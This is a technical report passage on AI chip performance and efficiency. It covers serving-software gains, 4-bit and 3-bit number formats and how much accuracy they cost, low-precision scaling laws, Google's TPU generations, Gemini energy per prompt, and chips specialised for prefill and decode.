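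Many of the gains that followed AgentX came from changes outside the arithmetic. SGLang, another serving program, had been preparing a new routine for almost every request because each had a different length. Using one routine for all lengths raised output by 27 per cent. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM had been converting the whole conversation into tokens at every turn, which took 185 milliseconds. Converting only the new text cut this to 11 milliseconds. Other changes reduce one kind of delay but increase another. Forcing SGLang to alternate more often between prefill and decode raised output by 141 per cent on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds, which would be unacceptable to most people using an agent interactively.

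These gains can't all be multiplied together, because they were measured on different systems and some of them remove the same waste, but they are still large enough to reverse a ranking. AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar on one of the DeepSeek V4 Pro comparisons until 21 August 2026, when an update to vLLM put the B200 ahead. Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell at high throughput, 1.5 to 1.9 times, is about as large as the gain from a year of software work on the GB200.

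The age of the software on each side therefore matters. Shan and colleagues compare Jalapeño and Rubin with the GB200 as it ran in 2025, so that all three chips are at a similar early stage. This is reasonable for judging the designs, since the new chips will improve as their software matures. A company buying chips in 2026 would compare the new chips with the GB200 and GB300 as they run in 2026, which makes the gains much smaller.

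## Accuracy experiments: what cheaper arithmetic does to the answers

Many of the benchmark results above depend on 4-bit numbers. Ibarra and colleagues note that CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, on both Rubin and the GB200. Rounding a model's numbers this coarsely changes some of its answers and can make it write more before it answers.

### What narrower numbers save

Developers usually release a model in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. An operator can quantise only the weights, or also the KV cache and the activations, which are the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. If only the weights are quantised, the chip reads fewer bytes but expands each weight back to a wider format before multiplying. If the activations are quantised too, it can use smaller multipliers. A multiplier for two n-bit integers adds up about n² one-bit products, so a 4-bit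 multiplier needs roughly a quarter of the circuitry of an 8-bit one, and designers can fit more of them on a chip. *ReSET* (2026) puts the B200's peak rate in NVFP4 at about four times its rate in BF16.

On a chip without circuits for a narrow format, fewer bits may save little energy or none. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) ran 24 quantised files of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder on a MacBook Air. The version with 7 billion weights used 663 millijoules per token at an average of 4.9 bits per weight and 585 at 3.2 bits, so a third fewer bits saved only 12 per cent of the energy. A file with 4.0 bits per weight used 848 millijoules. Unpacking the weights in software probably explains the difference, and a chip that unpacks them in its circuits would avoid most of that work.

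The energy saved by quantisation also depends on the length of prompts and answers. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that quantised models often used four to eight times less energy than 32-bit ones when prompts had 1,000 tokens or more, but saved only a moderate amount on tasks with long answers. The savings would be smaller against BF16 models, which already use half as many bytes per value as 32-bit ones.

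### How block scaling works

Four bits give only 16 codes. NVFP4 and its open counterpart MXFP4 both use one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so the available values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Most of a model's weights are far smaller than 1, so both formats group the weights into small blocks and store a scale for each block. The chip multiplies every value in the block by that scale.

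In MXFP4, 32 values share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per value. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes NVFP4 as having 16 values share an FP8 scale, with one further 32-bit scale for the whole table of weights. NVFP4 therefore uses 4.5 bits per value.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.21. MXFP4's usual rule gives a scale of 1/32, or 0.03125. Dividing 0.21 by that scale gives 6.72, but the format's largest value is 6, so the weight comes back as 0.1875, which is 11 per cent too small. NVFP4 allows a scale close to 0.21 ÷ 6. The nearest FP8 number is about 0.0352, so the weight comes back as 0.211.

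NVFP4 has its own weakness, which is that it can't represent any value between 4 and 6. A value that scales to 5 is therefore off by 20% whether it rounds up or down. In simulations with Llama 3.1 8B, *Four Over Six* (2025) attributes most of NVFP4's accuracy loss to values near the largest in their block, and very little to rounding the scales.

Smaller blocks are more accurate but take more bits per value. *Characterizing the Impact of NVFP4 Quantization for Low-Power Edge AI Deployment* (2026) varied the block size on small image classifiers. One of them, ResNet18, lost 0.9 points of accuracy when each value had its own scale, which takes 12 bits per value, and 3.0 points when every eight values shared a scale, which takes 5 bits per value.

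Software can recover part of the lost accuracy. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) cuts the average accuracy gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent with two changes to the scaling. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) improves accuracy by about 3 per cent by combining better rounding methods, and by a similar amount by widening activations and weights to 6 bits.

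A "4-bit model" usually has many parts stored in more than 4 bits. The Beam developers used NVFP4 only for the expert blocks and kept attention, the ordinary feed-forward layers and the KV cache in BF16. File names can also understate the number of bits. Patodiya found a file labelled as 3-bit that stored 5.66 bits per weight.

### Rubin's 3-bit lookup table

Nvidia's Rubin adds a format that replaces the fixed list of values with a separate table for each block of 8 by 64 weights. Each table holds eight FP8 numbers, and each weight is stored as a 3-bit index into it. The table takes 8 × 8 = 64 bits, which adds an eighth of a bit for each of the block's 512 weights, for a total of 3.125 bits per weight.

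Ibarra and colleagues apply this to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The model's size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

| Format | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Rubin GPUs needed (288 GB each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 1,575 GB | 6 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | about 1,488 GB | 6 |
| Lookup table | 3.125 | about 1,094 GB | 4 |

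The chip reads 26 per cent fewer bytes than it would with MXFP4. That would allow up to 1.36 times as many tokens a second in decode with very few users. The multiplication takes no less computation than in FP8, because the chip multiplies the FP8 numbers it looks up in the table.

This could raise or lower accuracy. Quantisation software can put the eight values where the weights of a block cluster, which a fixed list doesn't allow. But there are only eight values, and they have to suit 512 weights, whereas NVFP4 adapts its scale to every 16. Ibarra and colleagues expect the result to depend on how well the software fits the tables and on which sensitive layers stay in wider formats.

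### Accuracy at 8, 4 and 3 bits

The broadest controlled comparison is *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the HNLPU. They took a family of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and quantised each one in several ways. The table gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming, using the best rounding method they tried for each setting.

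| Weights in the model | BF16 | 8-bit weights, activations and cache | 4-bit weights only | 3-bit weights only | 4-bit weights, activations and cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 38.4 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | 64.2 | 63.9 | 61.6 | 52.9 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | 72.9 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 67.4 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 72.2 |

Quantising to eight bits caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The small gains are noise, helped by picking the best of several methods. Four-bit weights lowered accuracy by about a point. With fewer bits, or with 4-bit activations, the loss depends heavily on the size of the model. The choice of method matters as much as the number of bits. Using plain MXFP4 for weights, activations and cache lowered the largest model's score to 62.3, ten points below the best 4-bit method.

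Results from 2026 follow the same pattern at larger sizes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found that a model with 375 billion weights lost 0.6 points in NVFP4 and one with 32 billion lost 1.1. In a format of about 5 bits per weight, the 32-billion model lost nothing, the 7-billion model lost 2.1 points, the 3.7-billion model lost 6.9, and the 0.9-billion model lost 5.3.

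Models fail abruptly at the lowest precisions. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał (2026) found that a 17 GB file matched the 55 GB original on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests the model as an agent on a computer's command line. The smallest file, 6.2 GB and labelled as 1-bit, scored about as well as random guessing on graduate-level science questions. Patodiya saw a sudden failure at a milder setting, where a 3-billion-weight model solved 366 of 542 programming tasks at 5 bits per weight but only 7 at 4.1 bits. Quantising the same model with a calibration step restored part of its ability, so the average number of bits per weight does not by itself predict accuracy.

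Lower precision reduces accuracy more on harder questions. When Liu and colleagues converted the 32-billion-parameter model entirely to 4 bits with the best method, it lost 4.2 points on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 1.4 on an easier mathematics test and none on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

Long inputs also make the losses worse. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports average drops of 0.2 points for FP8 and between 1.8 and 6.9 points for three 4-bit methods. The drops grew with input length, and on retrieval tasks they were up to five times as large in other languages as in English. Coding agents are exposed to these losses because their inputs are very long, but most quantisation studies use short prompts.

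### Longer answers

A quantised model can give the right answer and still use more energy if it generates more tokens before reaching it. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, timed a 4-billion-weight model on a set of reasoning problems. It took 285 seconds in BF16 and 292 seconds with 4-bit weights, although the 4-bit version generated 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second.

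The extra length is small when accuracy holds. With 4-bit weights and a good rounding method, a 30-billion-weight model wrote about 4 per cent more on average, and with 3-bit weights it wrote 19 to 60 per cent more. The 4-billion-weight model at 3 bits wrote nearly four times as much with two of the methods. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-weight model at 3 bits fell from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent on a mathematics test while its reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

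Lotfi and colleagues also looked at where the two versions of that model diverge. At most steps, the original model gives one token nearly all the probability, and rounding errors don't change which token comes next. At a few steps, several tokens have similar probabilities, and there the rounded model more often produced words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which start another line of reasoning. In 139 of the 265 problems that the 3-bit model got wrong, it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The original did this 19 times. Making such words slightly less likely shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 per cent across several models, mostly without loss of accuracy.

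Some of the added length comes from wrong answers. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's wrong answers on GSM8K took 2.4 to 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as its right ones at every precision, so a version that fails more often writes more on average. In an extreme case from *STEPQuant* (2026), a Kimi model whose running memory was crudely rounded to 4 bits scored near zero on AIME and wrote 63,000 tokens per problem, almost reaching the limit.

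Quantisation may not lengthen answers in ordinary chat. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 750 chat-style questions with three quantised versions, whose answers were 0.3 to 5.4 per cent shorter.

### Scaling laws for precision and low-bit training

Scaling laws are formulas fitted to many training runs. A common one gives a model's loss as

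L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and E is the part that no model can remove. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, extended such laws to number formats. Training in fewer bits, they found, acts like reducing N. A developer with a fixed budget can then sometimes do better by training a larger model in lower precision.

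Quantising a model after training adds a separate loss. For a model of a given size, this loss grows with the amount of training data, D, until more data makes the quantised version worse. This is a problem for small models, which developers now train on very large amounts of text so that they are cheap to run.

These laws depend on the number format. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that an earlier precision law fitted the paper's low-bit floating-point training runs poorly, so its new law includes the block size and the numbers of exponent and fraction bits. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) gives a possible reason, using a model simple enough to allow proofs. In that model, rounding errors of a fixed size, as in integer formats, reduce both the effective number of weights and the effective amount of data. Errors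 proportional to the value, as in floating-point formats, reduce only the effective amount of data.

Training in 4 bits is harder than running a model in 4 bits. The fast circuits need both inputs of each multiplication in NVFP4, so training on them requires rounding the gradients (the corrections applied to the weights) as well as the weights and activations. *Four Over Six* suggests that the rounding of near-maximal values explains much of the accuracy loss in training too.

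A cheaper option is to train at full precision and then adjust the model with its weights rounded as they will be on the chip. Lian and colleagues did this with their 4-billion-parameter model at 3 bits, which then averaged 68 per cent correct with 9,500 tokens of reasoning. The best version without such training averaged 65 per cent with 12,000 tokens, and the model in BF16 averaged 73 per cent with 8,500. When the rounding software used encyclopedia articles instead of worked mathematics as its example text, the score was 28 per cent.

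### HC1, Jalapeño and Rubin

Taalas's hardwired chip, the HC1, stores Llama 3.1 8B in 3 and 6 bits. The newsletter The Kaitchup calls this very aggressive for that model and says it clearly affects quality, but gives no test scores. Its author worked on quantisation and evaluation for Taalas, which makes this an informed admission, and expects later chips to do much better.

Other experiments suggest how large the loss might be. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 per weight, so by the law of Kumar and colleagues it should be unusually sensitive to lower precision. A reasoning model built on it lost 19 points on AIME, a hard test, when Liu and colleagues stored its weights in 3 bits. Taalas's mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights should lose less than that, especially on easier tests. At 8 bits the loss is small. Fayyaz (2026), in *Understanding W8A8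 INT8 LLM quantization*, describes cutting the same model's memory use by 46 per cent with no loss of accuracy. A GPU running the 8-bit version would therefore give better answers than the HC1, but published scores don't show how much better.

Shan and colleagues found OpenAI's Jalapeño about as accurate as Nvidia's chips on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, for every model they saw running. A faulty routine or a misplaced table of weights would almost certainly have ruined the arithmetic, so the similar accuracy rules out gross errors and makes it unlikely that OpenAI gained its speed by running a badly damaged model.

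This test could miss smaller losses. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, and good models solve about 95 per cent of them. If two runs make their mistakes independently, their scores can differ by 1.7 points by chance. More importantly, the problems are too easy. When Liu and colleagues put their 32-billion-parameter model into plain MXFP4, its score fell from 94.4 to 93.3 on GSM8K, but from 61.7 to 35.8 on AIME. This example is relevant because Jalapeño's matrix engine uses MXFP formats. However, it is close to a worst case, because the cache was also in 4 bits and there was no correction for rounding. A convincing check would use hard problems and long inputs, and report how many tokens the model wrote.

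Rubin can also trade accuracy for speed in attention. It can keep two of every four match scores between a query and the keys, discard the others, and run the next multiplication at twice the rate. Ibarra and colleagues found no accuracy data from Nvidia for this feature, and CoreWeave's results don't appear to use it.

The harm from discarding scores would depend on how widely attention is spread. Suppose the chip keeps the two highest of every four scores. If the scores are 4, 1, 0 and 0, the softmax formula gives the discarded pair 3 per cent of the total weight. If they are 4, 3.9, 3.8 and 0, the discarded pair gets 31 per cent. A model that needs to combine many passages of a long document would presumably lose the most accuracy.

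### Equal accuracy, worked through

Suppose a specialised chip halves the energy per token by using narrower weights. Its gain per correct answer is then

2 × (tokens before ÷ tokens after) × (share correct after ÷ share correct before).

The table applies this to Lian and colleagues' measurements of the 30-billion-parameter model. The halving is an assumption, and the token counts cover only the reasoning.

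| | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Short programs (MBPP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 97%, 865 tokens | 86.7%, 18,587 tokens | 89%, 3,330 tokens |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ method) | 95%, 912 tokens | 86.7%, 18,277 tokens | 90%, 3,302 tokens |
| 3-bit weights (HQQ method) | 95%, 1,036 tokens | 63.3%, 21,183 tokens | 65%, 8,235 tokens |
| Gain per correct answer, 4-bit | 1.9× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
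| Gain per correct answer, 3-bit | 1.6× | 1.3× | 0.6× |

The chip keeps nearly all of its advantage at 4 bits, but at 3 bits it needs more energy per working program than the chip it was meant to beat. The GPTQ method did much better at 3 bits and would leave a gain of 1.2 on the programming test. Each test has 100 questions, except AIME, which has 30, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but a fall of 24 points is too large for that.

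Even these gains are overstated, because the other chip could also drop to the lower accuracy. In Patodiya's measurements on the laptop, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 73.1 per cent of the tasks at 4.9 bits, using 146 joules per solved task. At 3.2 bits it solved 67.0 per cent, using 141 joules per solved task. A new chip that ran this smaller file with half the energy would use 71 joules per solved task, which looks like a twofold gain over the laptop's 146.

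But the laptop can also run the 3-billion model at 5 bits, which solved 67.5 per cent of the tasks at 69 joules each, so at equal accuracy the new chip has no advantage. These numbers come from one family of coding models serving one user, and they would differ on a busy server. Still, the HC1's advantage could shrink in a similar way. Its estimated energy per token is a third to a sixth of a well-batched B200's. If a smaller, more carefully stored model could match the HC1's accuracy while halving the B200's energy use, that advantage would fall to between 1.5 and 3 times.

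Larger models in fewer bits are usually more accurate than smaller ones in more bits, down to about 4 bits per weight. Patodiya cites an earlier estimate that this stops being true near 3.5 bits, which fits the failure at 3.2 bits.

### Accuracy per watt and per joule

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured accuracy and energy together. They ran more than 20 models that fit on a personal computer on eight kinds of accelerator, using about a million chat and reasoning questions. They then divided the share of acceptable answers by the average power. Between 2023 and 2025, this ratio rose 5.3-fold for the best combination of model and accelerator. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. Per joule, the gain was 18-fold, with the same 3.1 from models but 5.9 from hardware. The hardware factor is larger per joule because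 newer machines also finish sooner.

The factor of 3.1 is the rise in accuracy, from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent of questions. Such a ratio has no fixed meaning when accuracy changes (see the opening section). Some of the time and energy saving in the hardware factor may come from the model rather than the chips, because the 2023 model used about 13 billion weights per token and the 2025 model about 5 billion.

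Their comparison of chips running identical models is more useful here because accuracy is equal. Nvidia's B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule of Apple's M4 Max. SambaNova's SN40L, a chip built for neural networks, achieved 6.5 to 7.4 times that of the M4 Max, or roughly three to five times that of the B200. Each chip handled one request at a time. On cloud hardware, serving 64 requests together raised accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold, so the comparison is weak evidence about a busy server.

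### How slowly compute buys accuracy

A chip that makes computation ten times cheaper lets a developer use ten times as much of it for training for the same money. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell roughly as training compute to the power −0.05 when they chose the best model size for each compute budget. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

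The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Cutting it from 2.0 to 1.78 raises the typical probability from 13.5 to 16.8 per cent. This can improve scores a lot on some tests and barely at all on others, and the law can't be used to convert loss into a share of correct answers.

The exponent comes from models of up to about 1.5 billion weights, trained with 2020 methods, and the formula has no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) fitted the version above that includes a floor, E, which they estimated at 1.69. In their fit, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by about 30 per cent, which lowers a total loss of 2.0 by only about 5 per cent. Neither law accounts for better data or algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given loss.

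Both laws concern training, but an operator can also use cheaper computation to let a trained model reason for longer, which raises accuracy on hard problems up to a point. Liu and colleagues found that quantised models generally gained less from extra reasoning than the BF16 originals, and that very long reasoning lowered accuracy again.

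## Records of deployed fleets: cost and energy in real service

Google has run its own accelerators in its data centres since 2015 and has published measurements of several generations. The first TPU did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt as a GPU of its day. The fourth generation did about twice as much per watt as a GPU of its day.

### Google's shrinking lead over the GPU

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, compared the first TPU with an Intel CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. They ran six neural networks, none of them a transformer, that represented 95 per cent of Google's demand for running trained models.

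The paper's headline figure is 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The low end is roughly the lead over the GPU, and the high end is roughly the lead over the CPU, which also fits the 80-fold figure in Hennessy and Patterson's lecture. Both ends of the range exclude the host server's power. Including it reduces the lead to 14- to 16-fold over the GPU and 17- to 34-fold over the CPU.

Part of the lead came from a limit on response time. The developers of one program needed 99 per cent of answers within 7 milliseconds, so the K80 had to use small batches and reached only 37 per cent of its highest throughput, while the TPU reached 80 per cent. Under that limit the TPU was 16.7 times as fast as the K80. Without the limit it would have been 7.7 times as fast, so batch size was already inflating comparisons between chips years before large language models were in service.

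*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) compares the fourth-generation TPU with Nvidia's A100 on MLPerf training tests. On BERT, an early transformer, the TPU was 1.15 times as fast and the A100 drew 1.93 times as much power. On ResNet, an image classifier, the ratios were 1.67 and 1.33. Multiplying the two ratios for each test shows that the TPU did about 2.2 times as much work per joule on both, although the speeds come from much larger systems than the power readings.

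The two chips in each pair in the table use the same generation of manufacturing process, so they differ mostly in design. Power is the maker's rating, except for TPU v4, where it is the highest power Google measured in production.

| | K80 (one of its two dies) | First TPU | A100 | TPU v4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | 28 nm | 28 nm | 7 nm | 7 nm |
| Peak rate (trillion operations/s) | 2.8, floating point | 92, 8-bit | 624, 8-bit | 275, 8-bit |
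| Power | 150 W | 75 W | 400 W | 192 W |
| Peak operations per joule (trillions) | 0.02 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Nvidia's peak rate per watt rose more than 80-fold from the K80 to the A100, while Google's hardly changed from the first TPU to TPU v4. The A100 has matrix units and fast 8-bit arithmetic, which the K80 lacked and which were the first TPU's two main advantages. Google's designers used their better manufacturing process to make TPU v4 able to train models, work as fast in 16 bits as in 8, and read its memory 35 times as fast as the first TPU.

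The A100 did less than half as much work per joule as TPU v4, although it looks slightly better on peak rates. Jouppi and colleagues suggest several reasons but are not sure how much each contributes. The TPU's large matrix units use each input 128 times after fetching it, compared with 4 times in the A100, and the TPU has four times as much on-chip SRAM. The A100 has about a hundred times as much register memory, to keep thousands of threads ready, and its die is about 40 per cent larger, so data may have to travel further.

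Little of the lead is visible in the specifications of Ironwood, the seventh generation. According to the chip-analysis site xpu.pub, the chip needs about as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell and has about the same peak rate in 8-bit floating point.

Google's TPU remained useful through a change in workload that would have made a chip hardwired for one of the 2016 models useless. Recurrent networks, an older design for text and speech, accounted for 29 per cent of Google's TPU use in 2016 and 2 per cent of its TPU v4 training in October 2022, when transformers accounted for 57 per cent.

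### Chips for training

Each training step runs the model on a batch of text to get predictions (the forward pass), calculates how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass) and adjusts the weights. Batches are large, so the speed of arithmetic usually limits each chip. But thousands of chips share the work and have to exchange results at every step, so the links between them matter as much as the chips.

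A failure anywhere can also stop the whole job. A TPU v4 supercomputer has 4,096 chips and 1,024 host computers. If each host works 99.9 per cent of the time and hosts fail independently, all 1,024 are working only 36 per cent of the time. Google therefore connects blocks of 64 chips through optical switches, which steer light with tiny mirrors and let an operator leave out a failed block. These switches account for less than 5 per cent of the system's cost and less than 3 per cent of its power.

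Jouppi and colleagues report that a large language model trained on this machine at about 60 per cent of the chips' peak rate on average. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, use 30 per cent as a rule of thumb for Nvidia GPUs. The two figures don't describe the same model, and GPU makers advertise peaks that their chips can't sustain. Even in tests built to maximise throughput, Nvidia's Hopper reached about 80 per cent of its peak and Blackwell somewhere in the 70s. So the TPU's advantage in utilisation is probably less than twofold. Training speed also depends on how the job is set up. On 512 TPUs, a better way of dividing the model and connecting the chips let one language model train 2.3 times as fast as it had with a novice's settings, and a similar search made GPT-3 1.2 times as fast as an expert's settings had.

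Google's earlier TPU generations roughly alternated between designs for inference and training, according to the hardware site ServeTheHome's report on Google's talk at Hot Chips 2026. In April 2026 Google announced one of each. The TPU 8t, for training, has more arithmetic capacity and twice the previous generation's bandwidth between chips, and connects up to 9,600 chips in one system. The TPU 8i, for inference, has more memory bandwidth and 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much as before. Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized this SRAM for the KV caches of reasoning models.

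Google claims that, compared with Ironwood, its previous TPU, both chips deliver up to twice the performance per watt and the 8i delivers 80 per cent more performance per dollar. These gains include general progress between chip generations, and nobody outside Google has confirmed them. Either chip can also do the other's work, though less efficiently, which protects Google if its mix of training and inference differs from its forecast.

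In November Google added two more systems, the TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, bringing its total to four new systems within a year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The 8i Max has twice the compute, SRAM and memory bandwidth of the 8i. Despite its name, the 8tx is mainly for confidential inference, though Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* also recommends it for small training jobs.

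### Which models run on custom chips

Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs, and Patel and colleagues state that it trained Gemini 3 only on TPUs. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on several kinds of hardware, including TPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic has committed to buying 400,000 Ironwood TPUs and renting about 600,000 more, and uses them mainly for training.

Anthropic is also the main known user of Amazon's Trainium. In April 2026 Anthropic reported using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Amazon had connected over 500,000 of them in its Project Rainier cluster, five times the size of the system behind Anthropic's previous models. Anthropic expected to have nearly a gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026. It has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years.

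These deployments show that custom chips can train a leading model. They are weaker evidence that the chips are cheaper or more efficient, because Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic also wants to depend less on Nvidia. Not every buyer would get the same results, either. SemiAnalysis reports that Trainium3's software first supported the programming modes that expert engineers at Amazon and Anthropic want. The mode that most researchers prefer was not due until mid-2026.

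### Energy per Gemini prompt

The best public record of energy in service comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured power at the machines that served the Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules.

| Where the energy went | Watt-hours per prompt |
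| --- | --- |
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 |
| Host processors and their memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The total includes the smaller models that sort and check prompts. It excludes training, users' own devices and the networks outside the machines.

A year earlier the median had been 33 times as high. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the fall to software, with a factor of 23 from improvements to the models and 1.4 from keeping machines busier. Together these make a factor of 32, which leaves almost nothing for a separate hardware factor. They do list custom chips among the likely reasons, along with smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, narrower number formats and speculative decoding, but they give no numbers for these. If newer TPUs joined the fleet during the year, their effect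 is presumably included in the factor of 23.

The 33-fold fall also depends on how Google calculates the median. It ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt. If a small model uses 0.1 watt-hours per prompt and a large one uses 3, raising the small model's share of prompts from 49 to 51 per cent cuts the median thirtyfold but the mean by only 4 per cent. Google reasonably prefers the median because a few very long requests distort the mean, but a change in which model answers most prompts could explain much of the fall. The measure also doesn't control for the difficulty of the prompts or the quality of the answers, so it doesn't compare energy use at equal accuracy.

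### Why service costs more than a benchmark

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated energy per prompt as in a benchmark, counting only working accelerators in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. The result was 0.10 watt-hours. Across the whole fleet, the accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours, so ordinary utilisation raises the figure by a factor of 1.4. Including hosts, idle machines and overhead raises it by another factor of 1.7, for a combined factor of 2.4.

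Operators keep some machines idle to cover traffic peaks and equipment failures, but an idle accelerator still draws a lot of power. TPU v4 draws 90 watts when idle, against an average of 170 in production. The first TPU was worse, and on one of six test programs Jouppi and colleagues found that it drew 88 per cent of its full power at a tenth of its full load. Each answer therefore took nearly nine times as much energy as at full load. The K80 drew 66 per cent, so the TPU's lead in performance per watt shrank by a quarter at that load. The TPU's designers had left out many power-saving features to finish sooner.

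Google's data centres use proportionally less electricity for cooling than the average data centre. In total, they use 9 per cent more electricity than the computers inside them, compared with the worldwide average of 57 per cent that Jouppi and colleagues cite. Running the same chip at Google instead of in an average data centre would use about 30 per cent less electricity.

Host computers limit how much energy a better accelerator can save. A chip that matched the speed of Google's accelerators on a tenth of the power would cut the total to between 0.08 and 0.10 watt-hours per prompt, a gain of two to three times instead of ten, because the hosts would still use 0.06. A chip that used the same power but worked ten times as fast would save much more, because every host, spare machine and cooling fan would serve ten times as many prompts. This would require hosts that can keep up and enough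 traffic to fill the machines.

Keeping chips busy is easier when each one can run many models. Google moves models between machines in near real time as demand changes. An owner of chips with a single model hardwired into them can't do that, and so needs enough chips to serve that model at its busiest hour.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

After separate chips for training and inference, the next step in specialisation is separate chips for the two phases of inference, prefill and decode. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) measures how each phase uses a GPU. Prefill reaches full memory bandwidth only briefly, while decode stays close to it throughout. Shrinking the GPU's large cache 16-fold made prefill read up to four times as much from memory but barely affected decode. A decode chip could therefore have much less arithmetic hardware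 and cache, and a prefill chip could use slower, cheaper memory.

*SPAD* (2025) simulates a pair of chips designed this way. For a coding workload, the best mixture was 18 prefill machines and 7 decode machines, which cut hardware cost by 41 per cent and rated power by 13 per cent compared with the best alternative. For conversation, where answers are longer, hardware cost fell by 19 to 31 per cent and power by 2 to 17 per cent, depending on the alternative. The savings are therefore mostly in equipment, with rather little in electricity. Using older GPUs as the decode machines didn't help, because an A100 has a suitable ratio of memory to arithmetic but too little of either to meet the required response times.

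Operators can get part of the benefit without new chips by giving each phase its own group of identical ones. *Crossflow* (2026) points out that engineers can then tune each group for its own task, and that a long prompt no longer interrupts other users' answers. Google has long served Gemini this way on TPUs.

The KV cache then has to travel from one group to the other. For Llama 3 70B and a 4,000-token prompt, the 1.3 GB cache takes about 0.4 seconds over a 25-gigabit network link and 0.1 seconds at 100 gigabits. At 128,000 tokens, the slower link would take about 13 seconds. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) modelled prefill on an A100 and decode on a rack of Groq chips. For most workloads, the combination answered sooner than either system alone, even over the slower link. It lost its advantage when the answer was a single token, because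 there was too little decoding to make up for the transfer time. The comparison covers response time, so it doesn't show which setup costs less or uses less energy.

The stronger objection is that traffic changes. In simulations of eight models, *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) found that separating the phases reduced throughput for every model when prompts were no longer than answers. With much longer prompts, separation helped seven of the eight. Also putting attention and the feed-forward network on different devices raised average throughput 1.5- to 1.8-fold with prompts up to 500 times as long as answers. At 1,000 times, the gain fell to 1.27-fold as the decode hardware sat idle more of the time.

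In real traffic, the amount of input a system has to process for each output token can vary widely. The median AgentX request had about 213 input tokens for every output token. If the system still holds 95 per cent of the input in its cache, it has to process only about 11 of those 213. If it holds 73 per cent, prefill work rises more than fivefold for the same requests.

A change in the mix of prefill and decode work can remove almost all of the saving from chips specialised for each phase. Suppose 100 general chips spend half their time on prefill and half on decode. An operator replaces them with 50 prefill chips and 50 decode chips, each as fast at its own phase and 30 per cent cheaper, so the bill falls from 100 units to 70. If prefill then grows to 70 per cent of the work, the 50 prefill chips can handle only 71 per cent of the traffic and more than half of the decode chips sit idle.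 The cost per request rises to 98 per cent of what it was with general chips.

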